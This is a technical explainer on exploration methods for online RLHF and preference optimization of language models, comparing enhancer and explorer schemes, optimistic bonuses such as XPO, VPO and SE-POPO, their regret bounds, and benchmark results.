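Three candidates might compare as follows with $c = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $V_t = \text{diag}(10, 1)$, the matrix from the earlier example with length and warmth. The KL distances are invented.

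| Difference from the main agent | Information $\Gamma_t$ | KL distance | KL cost | Largest possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of length | 0.32 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| One unit of warmth | 1.0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 units of warmth | 1.2 | 15 | 1.5 | None |

The candidate with 1.2 units of warmth offers the most information, but the condition excludes it because its cost of 1.5 is greater than 1.2. The enhancer is the candidate with one unit of warmth, because 1.0 is greater than 0.32.

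The same condition discourages comparisons with gibberish. If the main agent writes a nonsensical text with probability $e^{-50}$, a policy that always writes that text has a KL distance of 50 from the main agent and a penalty of 5. The policy qualifies only if its uncertainty is at least 5.

Exploration also stops by itself. Suppose each round adds one comparison that differs by one unit of warmth, while the main agent and the KL distances stay the same. After six rounds, the information from another such comparison falls to $1/\sqrt{7} = 0.38$, below its KL penalty of 0.4. The enhancer then switches to length, where a comparison still provides 0.32 of information with a penalty of 0.1. Once no other candidate provides more information than its penalty, the enhancer chooses the main agent's own policy, and the scheme becomes ordinary self-play.

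### What the guarantee covers

Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, so with $d$ features the enhancer can keep finding highly uncertain directions for only about $d \log d$ rounds. When even the enhancer's uncertainty is small, the inequality above leaves little room for any policy to improve on the main agent. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the main agent from at least one round comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes a total of

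$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\epsilon^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}}$$

comparisons, where $B$ limits the size of the feature weights. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of comparisons. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26 for $B = 1$ but about 22,600 for $B = 5$, because labels on pairs with very unequal scores are predictable and carry little information.

This guarantee holds without an initial dataset with good coverage, which Xiong and colleagues' simpler option of using the reference policy as the enhancer requires. For that option, the initial data must already contain some information about how the best policy's features differ from the reference policy's. As the main agent improves, its comparisons with the reference policy measure that difference more directly.

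Their analysis of this option also assumes that the initial dataset is about as large as the set of new comparisons. They consider this realistic because Llama 2's developers began with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more. However, a fixed reference policy does not help find a style that neither it nor the main agent writes.

### What replaces the enhancer in practice

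Nobody can calculate $\Gamma_t$ exactly for a neural network, because the network's features change during training. Xiong and colleagues therefore describe several substitutes. One, used by Claude's developers, is to compare responses from models at different stages of training. Llama 2's developers also changed the sampling temperature. A third is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the main agent and uses the one with the highest estimated reward.

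For best-of-$n$, the KL distance from the main agent cannot exceed $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With eight samples, the limit is 1.2, so the KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ is at most 0.12. The program therefore still limits the distance from the main agent, as the theory does, but it leaves out the theory's measure of information. It picks the response that the reward model scores highest, however uncertain that score is.

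How much this matters depends on where the reward model is wrong. In the earlier example, the policy writes a padded 600-word answer 99 per cent of the time and a good 60-word answer otherwise. Suppose the reward model wrongly prefers the long one. In the table, one response in each pair comes from the main agent, except in the best-and-worst row, where both come from the same eight samples. The temperature row treats each length as a single response.

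| Source of the other response | Pairs with one long and one short answer |
|---|---|
| Another sample from the main agent | 2% |
| Best of eight samples | 1% |
| Best and worst of the same eight samples | 8% |
| Main agent at double the temperature | 10% |
| Older checkpoint that writes each length half the time | 50% |
| Reference policy that writes the long answer 1% of the time | 98% |

Best-of-eight sampling produces the necessary comparison between a short and a long answer less often than random sampling does, because it nearly always selects another long answer. If the reward model correctly preferred the short answer, best-of-eight would select it for 8 per cent of prompts, compared with 1 per cent under random sampling. Best-of-$n$ finds rare responses that the reward model already rates highly, but can miss those it underrates. Pairing the best response with the worst, as SPPO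 and INPO do, avoids this failure when the pool contains both short and long answers.

An older checkpoint or a higher temperature can supply the missing contrast, but only by chance, because neither uses earlier comparisons. The checkpoint differs from the main agent in whatever training has changed, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common whether or not the resulting responses are informative.

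### The first experiments

Xiong and colleagues tested both options on models that are now small and old. In the first experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on helpfulness prompts. They used UltraRM-13B, a much larger reward model, in place of human judges and also to measure the final quality. Offline DPO used 77,000 comparisons between responses from one fixed model. The online method started with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, with the reference policy as the enhancer.

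| Method | UltraRM score | Score on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Online method with the reference policy as enhancer | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) trains a reward model on the fixed comparisons, uses it to select and label new responses from the policy, and runs DPO on them. Multi-step RSO does this in stages. Neither collects new labels from the judge, yet multi-step RSO achieved 0.44 points of the online method's 0.52-point gain over DPO. The gap between the online method and multi-step RSO was larger when GPT-4 compared each with DPO on 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred the online method 42 times and DPO 13 times, while multi-step RSO won against DPO 37 times and lost 24.

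The comparison with DPO changes both the freshness of the data and the source of the second response, so isolating the enhancer's effect would require a matching run in which the main agent wrote both responses. Average response length rose from 161 to 263 between the first and third rounds, which may explain part of the gain. But length alone cannot explain the final ranking, because RSO's responses were even longer, averaging 275.

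A larger experiment used Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and best-of-eight sampling. After three rounds of DPO, each on all the comparisons collected so far, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.2 per cent, well above that of the offline DPO version. Without the length correction, it was 30.5 per cent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM's bias towards long answers may have carried over to the policy. A later version with a stronger reward model and better prompts reached a length-corrected 34.8 per cent. None of these runs used the enhancer from the theory, which chooses responses by uncertainty.

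### An enhancer for the preference game

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* extends the two roles to preferences that may be circular. One practical reason is that a preference model can be more accurate than a reward model. When the researchers trained both from the same Llama 3 8B model on the same comparisons, the preference model chose correctly on 94.8 per cent of reasoning tests and the reward model on 87.8 per cent. They were about equally accurate on ordinary chat.

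The main agent looks for a policy that does well against every opponent, and the enhancer plays the opponent. The enhancer doesn't need to reach the equilibrium, because the game is symmetric and a copy of the main agent can serve as the other player once the main agent is close to the equilibrium. If the main agent is within $\epsilon$ of its best guaranteed result, the pair's duality gap (the sum of what each player could gain by changing policy alone) is at most $2\epsilon$.

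For a fixed dataset, the paper's algorithm keeps every preference model that fits the labels almost as well as the best one. It scores each policy by its worst result against any opponent under any of these models, then chooses the policy with the highest score. The error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is similar to the coefficient for unilateral coverage.

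The researchers doubt that $C$ is manageable for real language models. Responses are long, so small differences at each token multiply into enormous differences between whole responses. For example, they measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models of different sizes on 15,000 prompts. Data from one such model may be little help in learning about the other, which is a reason to collect comparisons during training.

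The online version trains an enhancer policy to maximise an uncertainty bonus relative to the main agent. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version's regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, without an exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. It also notes that every round requires fitting an explicit preference model and solving a minimax game, which is hard to do for a large language model. INPO avoids both steps by updating the policy directly from labelled pairs, but it has no comparable guarantee.

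### Why self-play can miss the equilibrium

Nan and colleagues prove that INPO cannot have such a guarantee in general. In their counterexample, response A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C are evenly matched. The reference policy almost always writes B, and writes A and C with probability $e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ each. With $\beta = 0.01$, the equilibrium policy instead writes A about 78 per cent of the time, C 21 per cent and B 1 per cent.

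INPO draws both responses from its current policy, which starts as the reference policy. Comparing response B with itself gives the same loss for every policy, so it doesn't change the policy. The policy can start learning only when it samples A or C by chance.

| $\beta$ | Reference policy's chance of writing A | Average number of pairs until A or C appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 37 |
| 0.025 | 0.005% | 5,500 |
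| 0.01 | 0.0000000014% | 18 billion |

Changing $\beta$ alone would not have this effect on a given reference policy, because the counterexample also makes A rarer as $\beta$ falls. A real model might write its best style often enough for ordinary sampling to find it. The result is a worst case, but it shows that updating the sampling policy in every round isn't always enough.

### ENPO: a cautious player and an adversarial explorer

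Nan and colleagues' Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) adds a second policy, the explorer, to a method like INPO. In each round, it pairs a response from an earlier main policy with one from the explorer. It then estimates how often each response beats fresh responses from the current main policy, and doesn't need the judge to compare the two paired responses directly.

If $\hat P(y)$ is that estimated win rate, the main loss for a pair is

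$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{m(y \mid x)}{m(y' \mid x)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y) - \hat P(y')\big)\Big)^2$$

where $m$ is the same mixture of the current and reference policies that INPO uses. If $y$ wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and $y'$ wins 40 per cent, training raises the log-odds of $y$ against $y'$ by $0.3\eta$ relative to the mixture. The explorer's response influences training even if it loses, because the update needs to know how badly it does.

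ENPO also samples some responses from the latest policy and adds a term that rewards the new policy for keeping them likely. On average, this term penalises the KL divergence from the latest policy to the new one. Nan and colleagues call this pessimistic exploitation. It makes each update more cautious, whereas optimism within a single policy would push that policy towards untested responses.

Training then chooses the explorer by looking for disagreements that the data have not settled. For any alternative policy $\pi$, let $f_\pi(y) = \log\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$ be its disagreement with the new main policy $\pi_t$ about a response. The explorer is the policy $\tilde\pi$ that maximises

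$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{t-1}} f_\pi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \tilde\pi} f_\pi(y')\big)^2}{\lambda + \sum_{s} \text{mean}_s\big[(f_\pi(y) - f_\pi(y'))^2\big]}$$

where $\text{mean}_s$ averages over the pairs from round $s$. The numerator is large when the alternative and the main policy disagree about how the explorer's responses compare with those of the previous policy. The denominator is large when they already disagree about the pairs in the data, since the labels for those pairs help to show which of them is right.

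Suppose the difference in the numerator is 3 and $\lambda = 1$. If the two policies agree on all past pairs, the ratio is $9/1 = 9$. If their average squared disagreement was 1 in each of nine earlier rounds, the ratio is $9/10 = 0.9$, because the data already distinguish them. If the disagreements were linear in a fixed set of features, maximising this ratio would be almost the same as maximising the squared uncertainty in Xiong and colleagues' scheme.

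In the counterexample, every early pair compares B with B, so the sum in the denominator is zero. The ratio is then largest for an explorer that often writes A or C. These responses can enter the data in the second round rather than after billions of random draws.

ENPO's regret bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a measure of how complex the set of policies is, and it does not depend exponentially on $1/\beta$. The method needs neither a separate preference model nor a solution to a minimax game. However, the bound assumes that the set of policies is finite and contains the equilibrium and almost every policy the exact update could reach.

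The guarantee also requires many comparisons. In round $t$, the theoretical version adds $t$ pairs to the data and compares every response collected so far with $t$ new responses. This takes $t^2(t+1)$ judgements, or 1,100 in round 10 and about a million in round 100. The total over 100 rounds is nearly 26 million. Nan and colleagues say better sampling might reduce the number, but they did not try to minimise it.

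### BENPO: choosing the opponent's response directly

Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO) is a second theoretical algorithm that explores one response at a time. It fits a preference model to the labels, solves the game under that model, and draws a response $y_t$ from the solution. It then considers every possible reply $y'$ and gives each one the bonus

$$\min\Bigg\{1,\; \sqrt{\gamma_t}\,\max_{P,P'}\frac{|P(y_t \succ y') - P'(y_t \succ y')|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{s<t}\big(P(y_s \succ \hat y_s) - P'(y_s \succ \hat y_s)\big)^2}}\Bigg\}$$

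Here $P$ and $P'$ are any two candidate preference models, $\hat y_s$ is the reply chosen in an earlier round, and $\gamma_t$ sets the size of the bonus. The judge compares $y_t$ with the reply with the largest bonus.

Suppose, as before, that judges have compared style A with B and C with B, but never A with C. Two preference models could match both known win rates, yet one could give A a 90 per cent chance of beating C and the other 10 per cent. The second player therefore receives a large bonus for writing C when the main policy writes A.

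BENPO's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$ and still avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. Going from 100 to 10,000 rounds would increase $\sqrt{T}$ tenfold but only double $\log T$. But each round requires solving the estimated game exactly and searching over every possible reply. Neither is feasible for a language model, and Nan and colleagues use BENPO only for theory.

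### What remains of the explorer in DENPO

For their experiments, Nan and colleagues developed a simpler version called Direct ENPO (DENPO). For each prompt, the main policy and the explorer each supply one candidate response, and the current policy supplies four more. Comparing each candidate with those four responses gives eight comparisons, half of which include the explorer's response.

The explorer no longer comes from the ratio above. DENPO looks at pairs already in the data and checks which response gained more probability, relative to its previous level, in the main policy's latest update. It treats that response as the winner and trains the explorer on the pair with DPO, using the main policy from before the update as the reference. The best explorer for the objective behind this loss is

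$$\tilde\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is the weight of a KL penalty. With $b = 1$, the explorer is simply the new main policy. With a smaller $b$, it goes further in the direction of the latest update. If the update raised a style from 2 to 4 per cent of responses, an explorer with $b = 0.5$ would use it about 8 per cent of the time. If the update lowered the style from 2 to 1 per cent, the explorer would use it only 0.5 per cent of the time.

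The simpler loss departs substantially from the theory. To derive it, Nan and colleagues replace the search for an unresolved alternative with a comparison between the last two main policies, and they replace the denominator, which measured what the data had already settled, with a KL penalty. The resulting explorer can show what happens if the current trend continues, which may expose that trend's weaknesses early. But it doesn't estimate uncertainty, and with $b$ below 1 it would abandon a declining style faster than the main policy does.

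The experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The Skywork reward model supplied the preferences, so the comparison does not test circular preferences. The researchers trained INPO and DENPO three times at each of four step sizes. The table shows average length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Step size | INPO, AlpacaEval | DENPO, AlpacaEval | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
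|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Twice the default | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| Four times | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| Eight times | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

The starting model scored 28.6 per cent on AlpacaEval and 36.4 on Arena-Hard. XPO, which explores with a single policy, reached 40.8 and 45.3.

At the default step size, DENPO was no better than INPO. It did better with larger steps, which lowered INPO's scores but generally raised DENPO's. At eight times the default, INPO fell below the starting model on both benchmarks. This pattern is at least as much evidence for the cautious update as for the explorer, because keeping the new policy close to the last one would prevent damage from large steps. The last two rows also use a weaker KL penalty, half and then a quarter of the default for both methods.

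Nan and colleagues do not test the explorer and the cautious update separately. DENPO also uses the judge to estimate win rates from several comparisons, while INPO uses it to pick the best and worst of eight responses. The experiment is therefore evidence for DENPO as a whole, not for the explorer in particular. All four benchmarks measure the quality of the final policy, not whether the explorer made the comparisons more varied.

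With each method at its best step size, DENPO led by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Nan and colleagues say the variation between runs is much smaller than such gains. This is true on AlpacaEval with a smaller GPT-4o model as judge, where DENPO led by 4.6 points and the standard deviation between its runs was 1.0. The claim is less convincing for the GPT-4 Turbo result, where the standard deviation was 1.5, and it is false for MT-Bench, where DENPO led by 0.05 points and the standard deviation was 0.09.

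DENPO outperformed INPO with fewer comparisons but more computation. After two rounds and 320,000 comparisons, DENPO scored 46.9 on AlpacaEval and 53.0 on Arena-Hard, higher than INPO scored after three rounds and 600,000 comparisons. Each DENPO round took 15.9 GPU-hours, compared with 7.2 for INPO, partly because DENPO trains two policies.

To allow for this, the researchers continued one INPO run for six rounds, which took about as much computing time as three rounds of DENPO. INPO got worse with the extra training and finished at 37.8 on AlpacaEval, against 46.5 for DENPO, but its best score during the run was 45.2. On Arena-Hard, the best scores were 51.8 for INPO and 54.0 for DENPO. With equal computing time and INPO stopped at its best point, DENPO's advantage was therefore one or two points in a single run.

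### PbPO: an enhancer and a worst-case reward model

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) returns to single scores and combines an enhancer with a more cautious main policy. The method, PbPO, first chooses an enhancer whose average features differ from those of the previous main policy in the most uncertain direction. The enhancer and the previous main policy then each generate one response, and the judge labels the pair.

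PbPO calculates the enhancer's uncertainty with almost the same formula as Xiong and colleagues' scheme, but it doesn't limit the enhancer's KL distance. In the example with length and warmth, PbPO would choose the candidate with 1.2 units of warmth, which Xiong and colleagues' condition excludes. PbPO can therefore reach unusual responses sooner, but it may also use labels on responses that could not belong to the best policy, including gibberish with unfamiliar features.

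After the judge labels the new pair, PbPO keeps a set $\mathcal{R}_k$ of reward models that explain all the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. The new main policy is

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_k}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{k-1}}[r(x,y)]\Big)$$

The program scores each policy by its smallest improvement over the previous policy across all plausible reward models. It can always keep the previous policy, which scores zero, so the policy it chooses never scores below zero. If the true reward model is one of the plausible ones, the new policy therefore cannot be worse than the old one.

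This helps with the padded 600-word answer. One reward model that fits the labels on short answers scores it 27 points above the 60-word answer, but another could fit them equally well and score it 5 points below. PbPO counts a move to the padded answer as a loss of 5 points, so it keeps the short answer until a new comparison rules out one of the models. The enhancer has an incentive to write the padded answer because that answer's features are far from anything in the data.

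Jia calls this second step both reward-aware exploration and exploitation. But a worst-case estimate makes the main policy avoid uncertain responses, so the deliberate exploration comes from the enhancer. This resembles ENPO, which also pairs a cautious main policy with a second policy that collects the missing evidence.

Jia proves that PbPO's regret after $K$ comparisons is at most proportional to $\kappa d\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do better than $d\sqrt{K}$ in the worst case, so the bound is nearly optimal if $\kappa$ is small. The constant $\kappa$ grows with the largest possible difference between two scores, from about 10 when that difference is 2 points to about 150 when it is 5.

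In theory, PbPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\epsilon$, the same form as Xiong and colleagues' result. The worst-case reward model therefore doesn't improve the theoretical rate at which PbPO learns. The theoretical version also updates its policies after every comparison, while Xiong and colleagues' method needs only about $d \log d$ large rounds.

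If a reward model instead scores each of a response's $H$ tokens, the upper bound becomes $\kappa dH^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ and the lower bound becomes $dH\sqrt{K}$. The upper bound is then $\kappa\sqrt{H}$ times the lower bound, and $\sqrt{H}$ is about 22 for a 500-token response.

The practical version updates the policies after each batch of comparisons. It replaces the exact set of plausible reward models with a single adversarial one, trained to fit the labels while making the main policy's improvement look as small as possible. Training alternates between several updates of this reward model and one update of the policy. This takes much less compute than searching the whole set, but the proof does not cover the approximation.

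Jia tested PbPO on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and school mathematics, averaging accuracy over three random seeds, and reports that it consistently beat earlier preference-training methods. Measuring accuracy on questions with known answers helps check that the policy improved on more than its own reward model's scores. The accuracy gains are only indirect evidence about the enhancer, because the worst-case training could raise accuracy even if the comparisons were no more informative.

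## Can one policy exploit and explore at once?

A separate explorer is a second policy that must be trained and stored. Optimistic methods avoid this by changing the main policy's loss so that the policy favours responses that might be good given the labels so far. The main policy generates one response in each pair, and the other comes from a sampler that needs no separate exploration training, such as the reference policy or an earlier checkpoint.

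The idea is old in reinforcement learning. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* as acting on the most optimistic view of the world that fits the data. The policy earns a high reward if that view is correct, and otherwise the resulting labels help to correct it.

### From an optimistic reward model to a one-line bonus

Ordinary RLHF chooses the reward model $r$ that minimises $\ell(r, D)$, the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons $D$. The optimistic version also gives credit to reward models that promise a high score:

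$$\min_r\; \ell(r, D) - \alpha J^*(r), \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$J^*(r)$ is what the best policy could achieve if $r$ were true, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Adding a constant to every score raises $J^*(r)$ by that constant but doesn't change how well $r$ explains the labels, so the objective can be increased without limit. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, prevent this by choosing a calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ and requiring its average score to be zero. $J^*(r)$ then measures how much better than $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ the best policy could be.

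The same inversion that gives DPO removes the reward model. If $\pi$ is the best policy for $r$, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

and the constant $c(x)$, averaged over prompts, equals $J^*(r)$. Averaging both sides over the calibration policy's responses makes the left-hand side zero, which leaves

$$J^*(r) = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

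The reference policy's part of this is fixed, so it drops out of the training loss:

$$\min_\pi\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D) + \alpha\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The bonus is therefore a single extra term that makes the calibration policy's responses less likely, without measuring uncertainty. The probability taken from those responses must move to others. The DPO term discourages moving it to responses that have already lost comparisons, but not to responses about which the labels provide little information.

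For example, suppose the reference policy uses three styles, A, B and C, equally often, with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The calibration policy always writes A, so A's score is fixed at 0. Many comparisons have shown B to be equal to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. Ordinary training might leave C's score at 0, in which case the policy would write C a third of the time. Optimism raises C's score to the highest value allowed. If that is 2, the policy writes C 79 per cent of the time. Suppose judges then compare C with A ten times. If C wins only two, the policy writes C 12 per cent of the time, barely above the 11 per cent it would without the bonus. If C wins eight, the policy still writes it 78 per cent of the time.

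For fixed datasets, Cen and colleagues recommend reversing the sign of the bonus, which makes the method pessimistic. The pessimistic method keeps the calibration policy's responses likely, much as ENPO's cautious update does for the latest policy's responses.

### XPO, VPO and SELM

Three groups independently proposed versions of this loss in May 2024: value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), by Cen and colleagues; exploratory preference optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues; and Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM). Cen and colleagues point out that XPO and SELM amount to different choices of calibration policy. The methods also differ in which responses they send to the judge.

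| Method | Calibration policy | Responses compared | Theoretical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Any fixed policy | Two from the current policy | Grows exponentially with $1/\beta$ |
| XPO | Reference policy | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | Grows exponentially with the range of scores, but not with $1/\beta$ |
| SELM | Reference policy | One from each, according to a later analysis | None |

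The choice of sampler changes the data. When the optimistic policy in the example writes C 79 per cent of the time, two draws from it pair C with another style 34 per cent of the time. Replacing one draw with a response from the reference policy raises this to 60 per cent. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring properly when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their proof also allows other samplers, including any fixed policy or a random choice among all earlier versions of the policy.

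XPO's guarantee addresses the failure of passive exploration. Xie and colleagues construct a case with only two possible responses in which online DPO may stay well short of the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 when $\beta = 0.01$. The number of rounds XPO needs depends instead on coverability, the largest density ratio between any policy under consideration and the best possible distribution for collecting data. With two responses, coverability is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy produces the better one.

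VPO has no such protection. Its regret bound contains the factor $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the feature weights. With $C = 1$, the factor is about 20 when $\beta = 1$ and about 163,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Both proofs assume that training finds the policy with the lowest loss. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the optimistic term makes the loss non-convex, so training can get stuck, and they expect the problem to worsen as $\beta$ approaches zero. Small $\beta$ is also where deliberate exploration should help most.

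### How much did the bonus help?

In a simulated choice among ten options, VPO with a suitable $\alpha$ did slightly worse than ordinary learning for the first 100 rounds and better over the long run, as one would expect if exploration reduces reward at first. On language models, the results are harder to tell apart. The table shows length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 from two separate experiments, each comparing an optimistic method with iterated DPO.

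| Method and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 3 8B | 23.3 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| XPO, Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 24.7 | 29.4 |
| DPO, Zephyr 7B | 20.5 | 22.1 | 22.2 |
| VPO, Zephyr 7B | 22.5 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

VPO and DPO finished level, and the score of 22.5 that Cen and colleagues highlight for VPO comes from its first round. VPO kept a small lead on MT-Bench, with 7.61 out of ten against DPO's 7.46. The DPO figures were taken from the SELM paper, so they are not from a matched run.

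XPO's comparison is cleaner because the DPO baseline is the same program with $\alpha = 0$. XPO scored two points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, XPO scored 76.0 per cent and DPO scored 72.9, slightly below the starting model. But Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on the chat benchmarks can vary by three or four points between random seeds, which is more than XPO's lead.

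They also compared XPO with a published model whose developers had paired the best and worst of eight responses, a simple way to explore by selection. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval, higher than XPO, but its 23.1 on Arena-Hard was below XPO's 27.2. XPO generated only a quarter as many responses.

### Why a weak opponent wastes labels

XPO's bound still grows exponentially with the range of scores, $R_{\max}$. Xie and colleagues considered this intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential growth to the choice of opponent, which an algorithm can change.

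The information in a label, which is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for a win probability of $p$, shrinks quickly as the gap between the scores grows:

| Score gap | Stronger response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Labels that carry as much information as one even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 746 |

For large gaps, each extra point divides the information by about 2.7, so the number of labels needed grows exponentially.

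Suppose the reference policy always writes a weak response with a score of 0, and the current policy has found two strong ones with scores of 7 and 8. If judges compare the strong responses directly, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to put that win rate two standard errors above an even split. If judges instead compare each strong response only with the weak one, the strong responses win 99.91 and 99.97 per cent of the time. Distinguishing those rates with the same confidence takes about 15,000 comparisons for each strong response. Comparisons with the weak response show that both strong ones are good, but improving the policy further requires knowing which is better.

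Chen and colleagues state the same point as an approximate formula. Labels help the model predict preferences, and the resulting error in a score is roughly the error in the predicted preference divided by $p(1-p)$. At a score gap of 8, a preference error of 0.0001 corresponds to a score error of about 0.3 points.

This counts against both XPO's sampler and Xiong and colleagues' option of using the reference policy as the enhancer. A large gap is likely when one answer is clearly right, as in a mathematics problem with a single solution.

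### SE-POPO: a bounded bonus and a rising opponent

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, makes two changes. Its bonus is the probability of beating the sampler instead of the achievable reward:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\Big)\right]$$

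A probability cannot exceed 1, so optimism about a response that already beats the sampler nearly every time adds little to the bonus. Raising the response's estimated lead from 8 points to 20 would add 12 points to a reward-based bonus, but only 0.0003 to this probability-based one.

The second change is to replace the sampler at intervals. Within an interval, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed sampler. At the end, a random mixture of the interval's policies becomes the next sampler. The first sampler is the reference policy, which may be very weak, but the labels only need to be informative enough to train a substantially better policy. Suppose the best response scores 8 points higher than the sampler's and so beats it 99.97 per cent of the time. A policy whose response beats the sampler's only 90 per cent of the time is still far from the best, but its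 response scores 2.2 points higher. Once that policy becomes the sampler, the best response leads by less than 6 points, and labels about it carry more information.

The proof needs about $R_{\max}$ intervals. When a response is at most one point above the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, with no exponential factor. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy is then at most proportional to

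$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7 \log|\mathcal{R}|}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models. Doubling the range of scores from 4 to 8 multiplies this bound by 128. It multiplies the exponential factor in XPO's requirement, $e^{4R_{\max}}$, by about nine million.

Seventh-power growth is still steep. The result also requires preference probabilities to be a weighted sum of known features, although an appendix extends the theory beyond that case. The weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$, must also shrink as training gets longer, because the bound on lost preferences contains a term proportional to $\beta T$ that would eventually dominate if $\beta$ were fixed. The guarantee therefore applies to training in which the penalty only weakly holds the policy near the reference policy.

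Calculating the exact bonus would require fresh responses from the policy throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They also tried reweighting the sampler's responses to stand in for fresh ones, with very poor results. Their practical version keeps only the part that concerns the sampler:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\Big)\right]$$

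Like XPO's bonus, this makes the sampler's responses less likely, but the logistic function limits the benefit. Chen and colleagues prove that the simplification does little harm when $\beta$ is small.

Llama 3 8B was trained for three rounds with each method. The first two columns give win rates as judged by the reward model that supplied the training labels. The first column uses prompts like those in training, and the second uses AlpacaEval's prompts. The third column gives the standard length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0.

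| Method | Familiar prompts | AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

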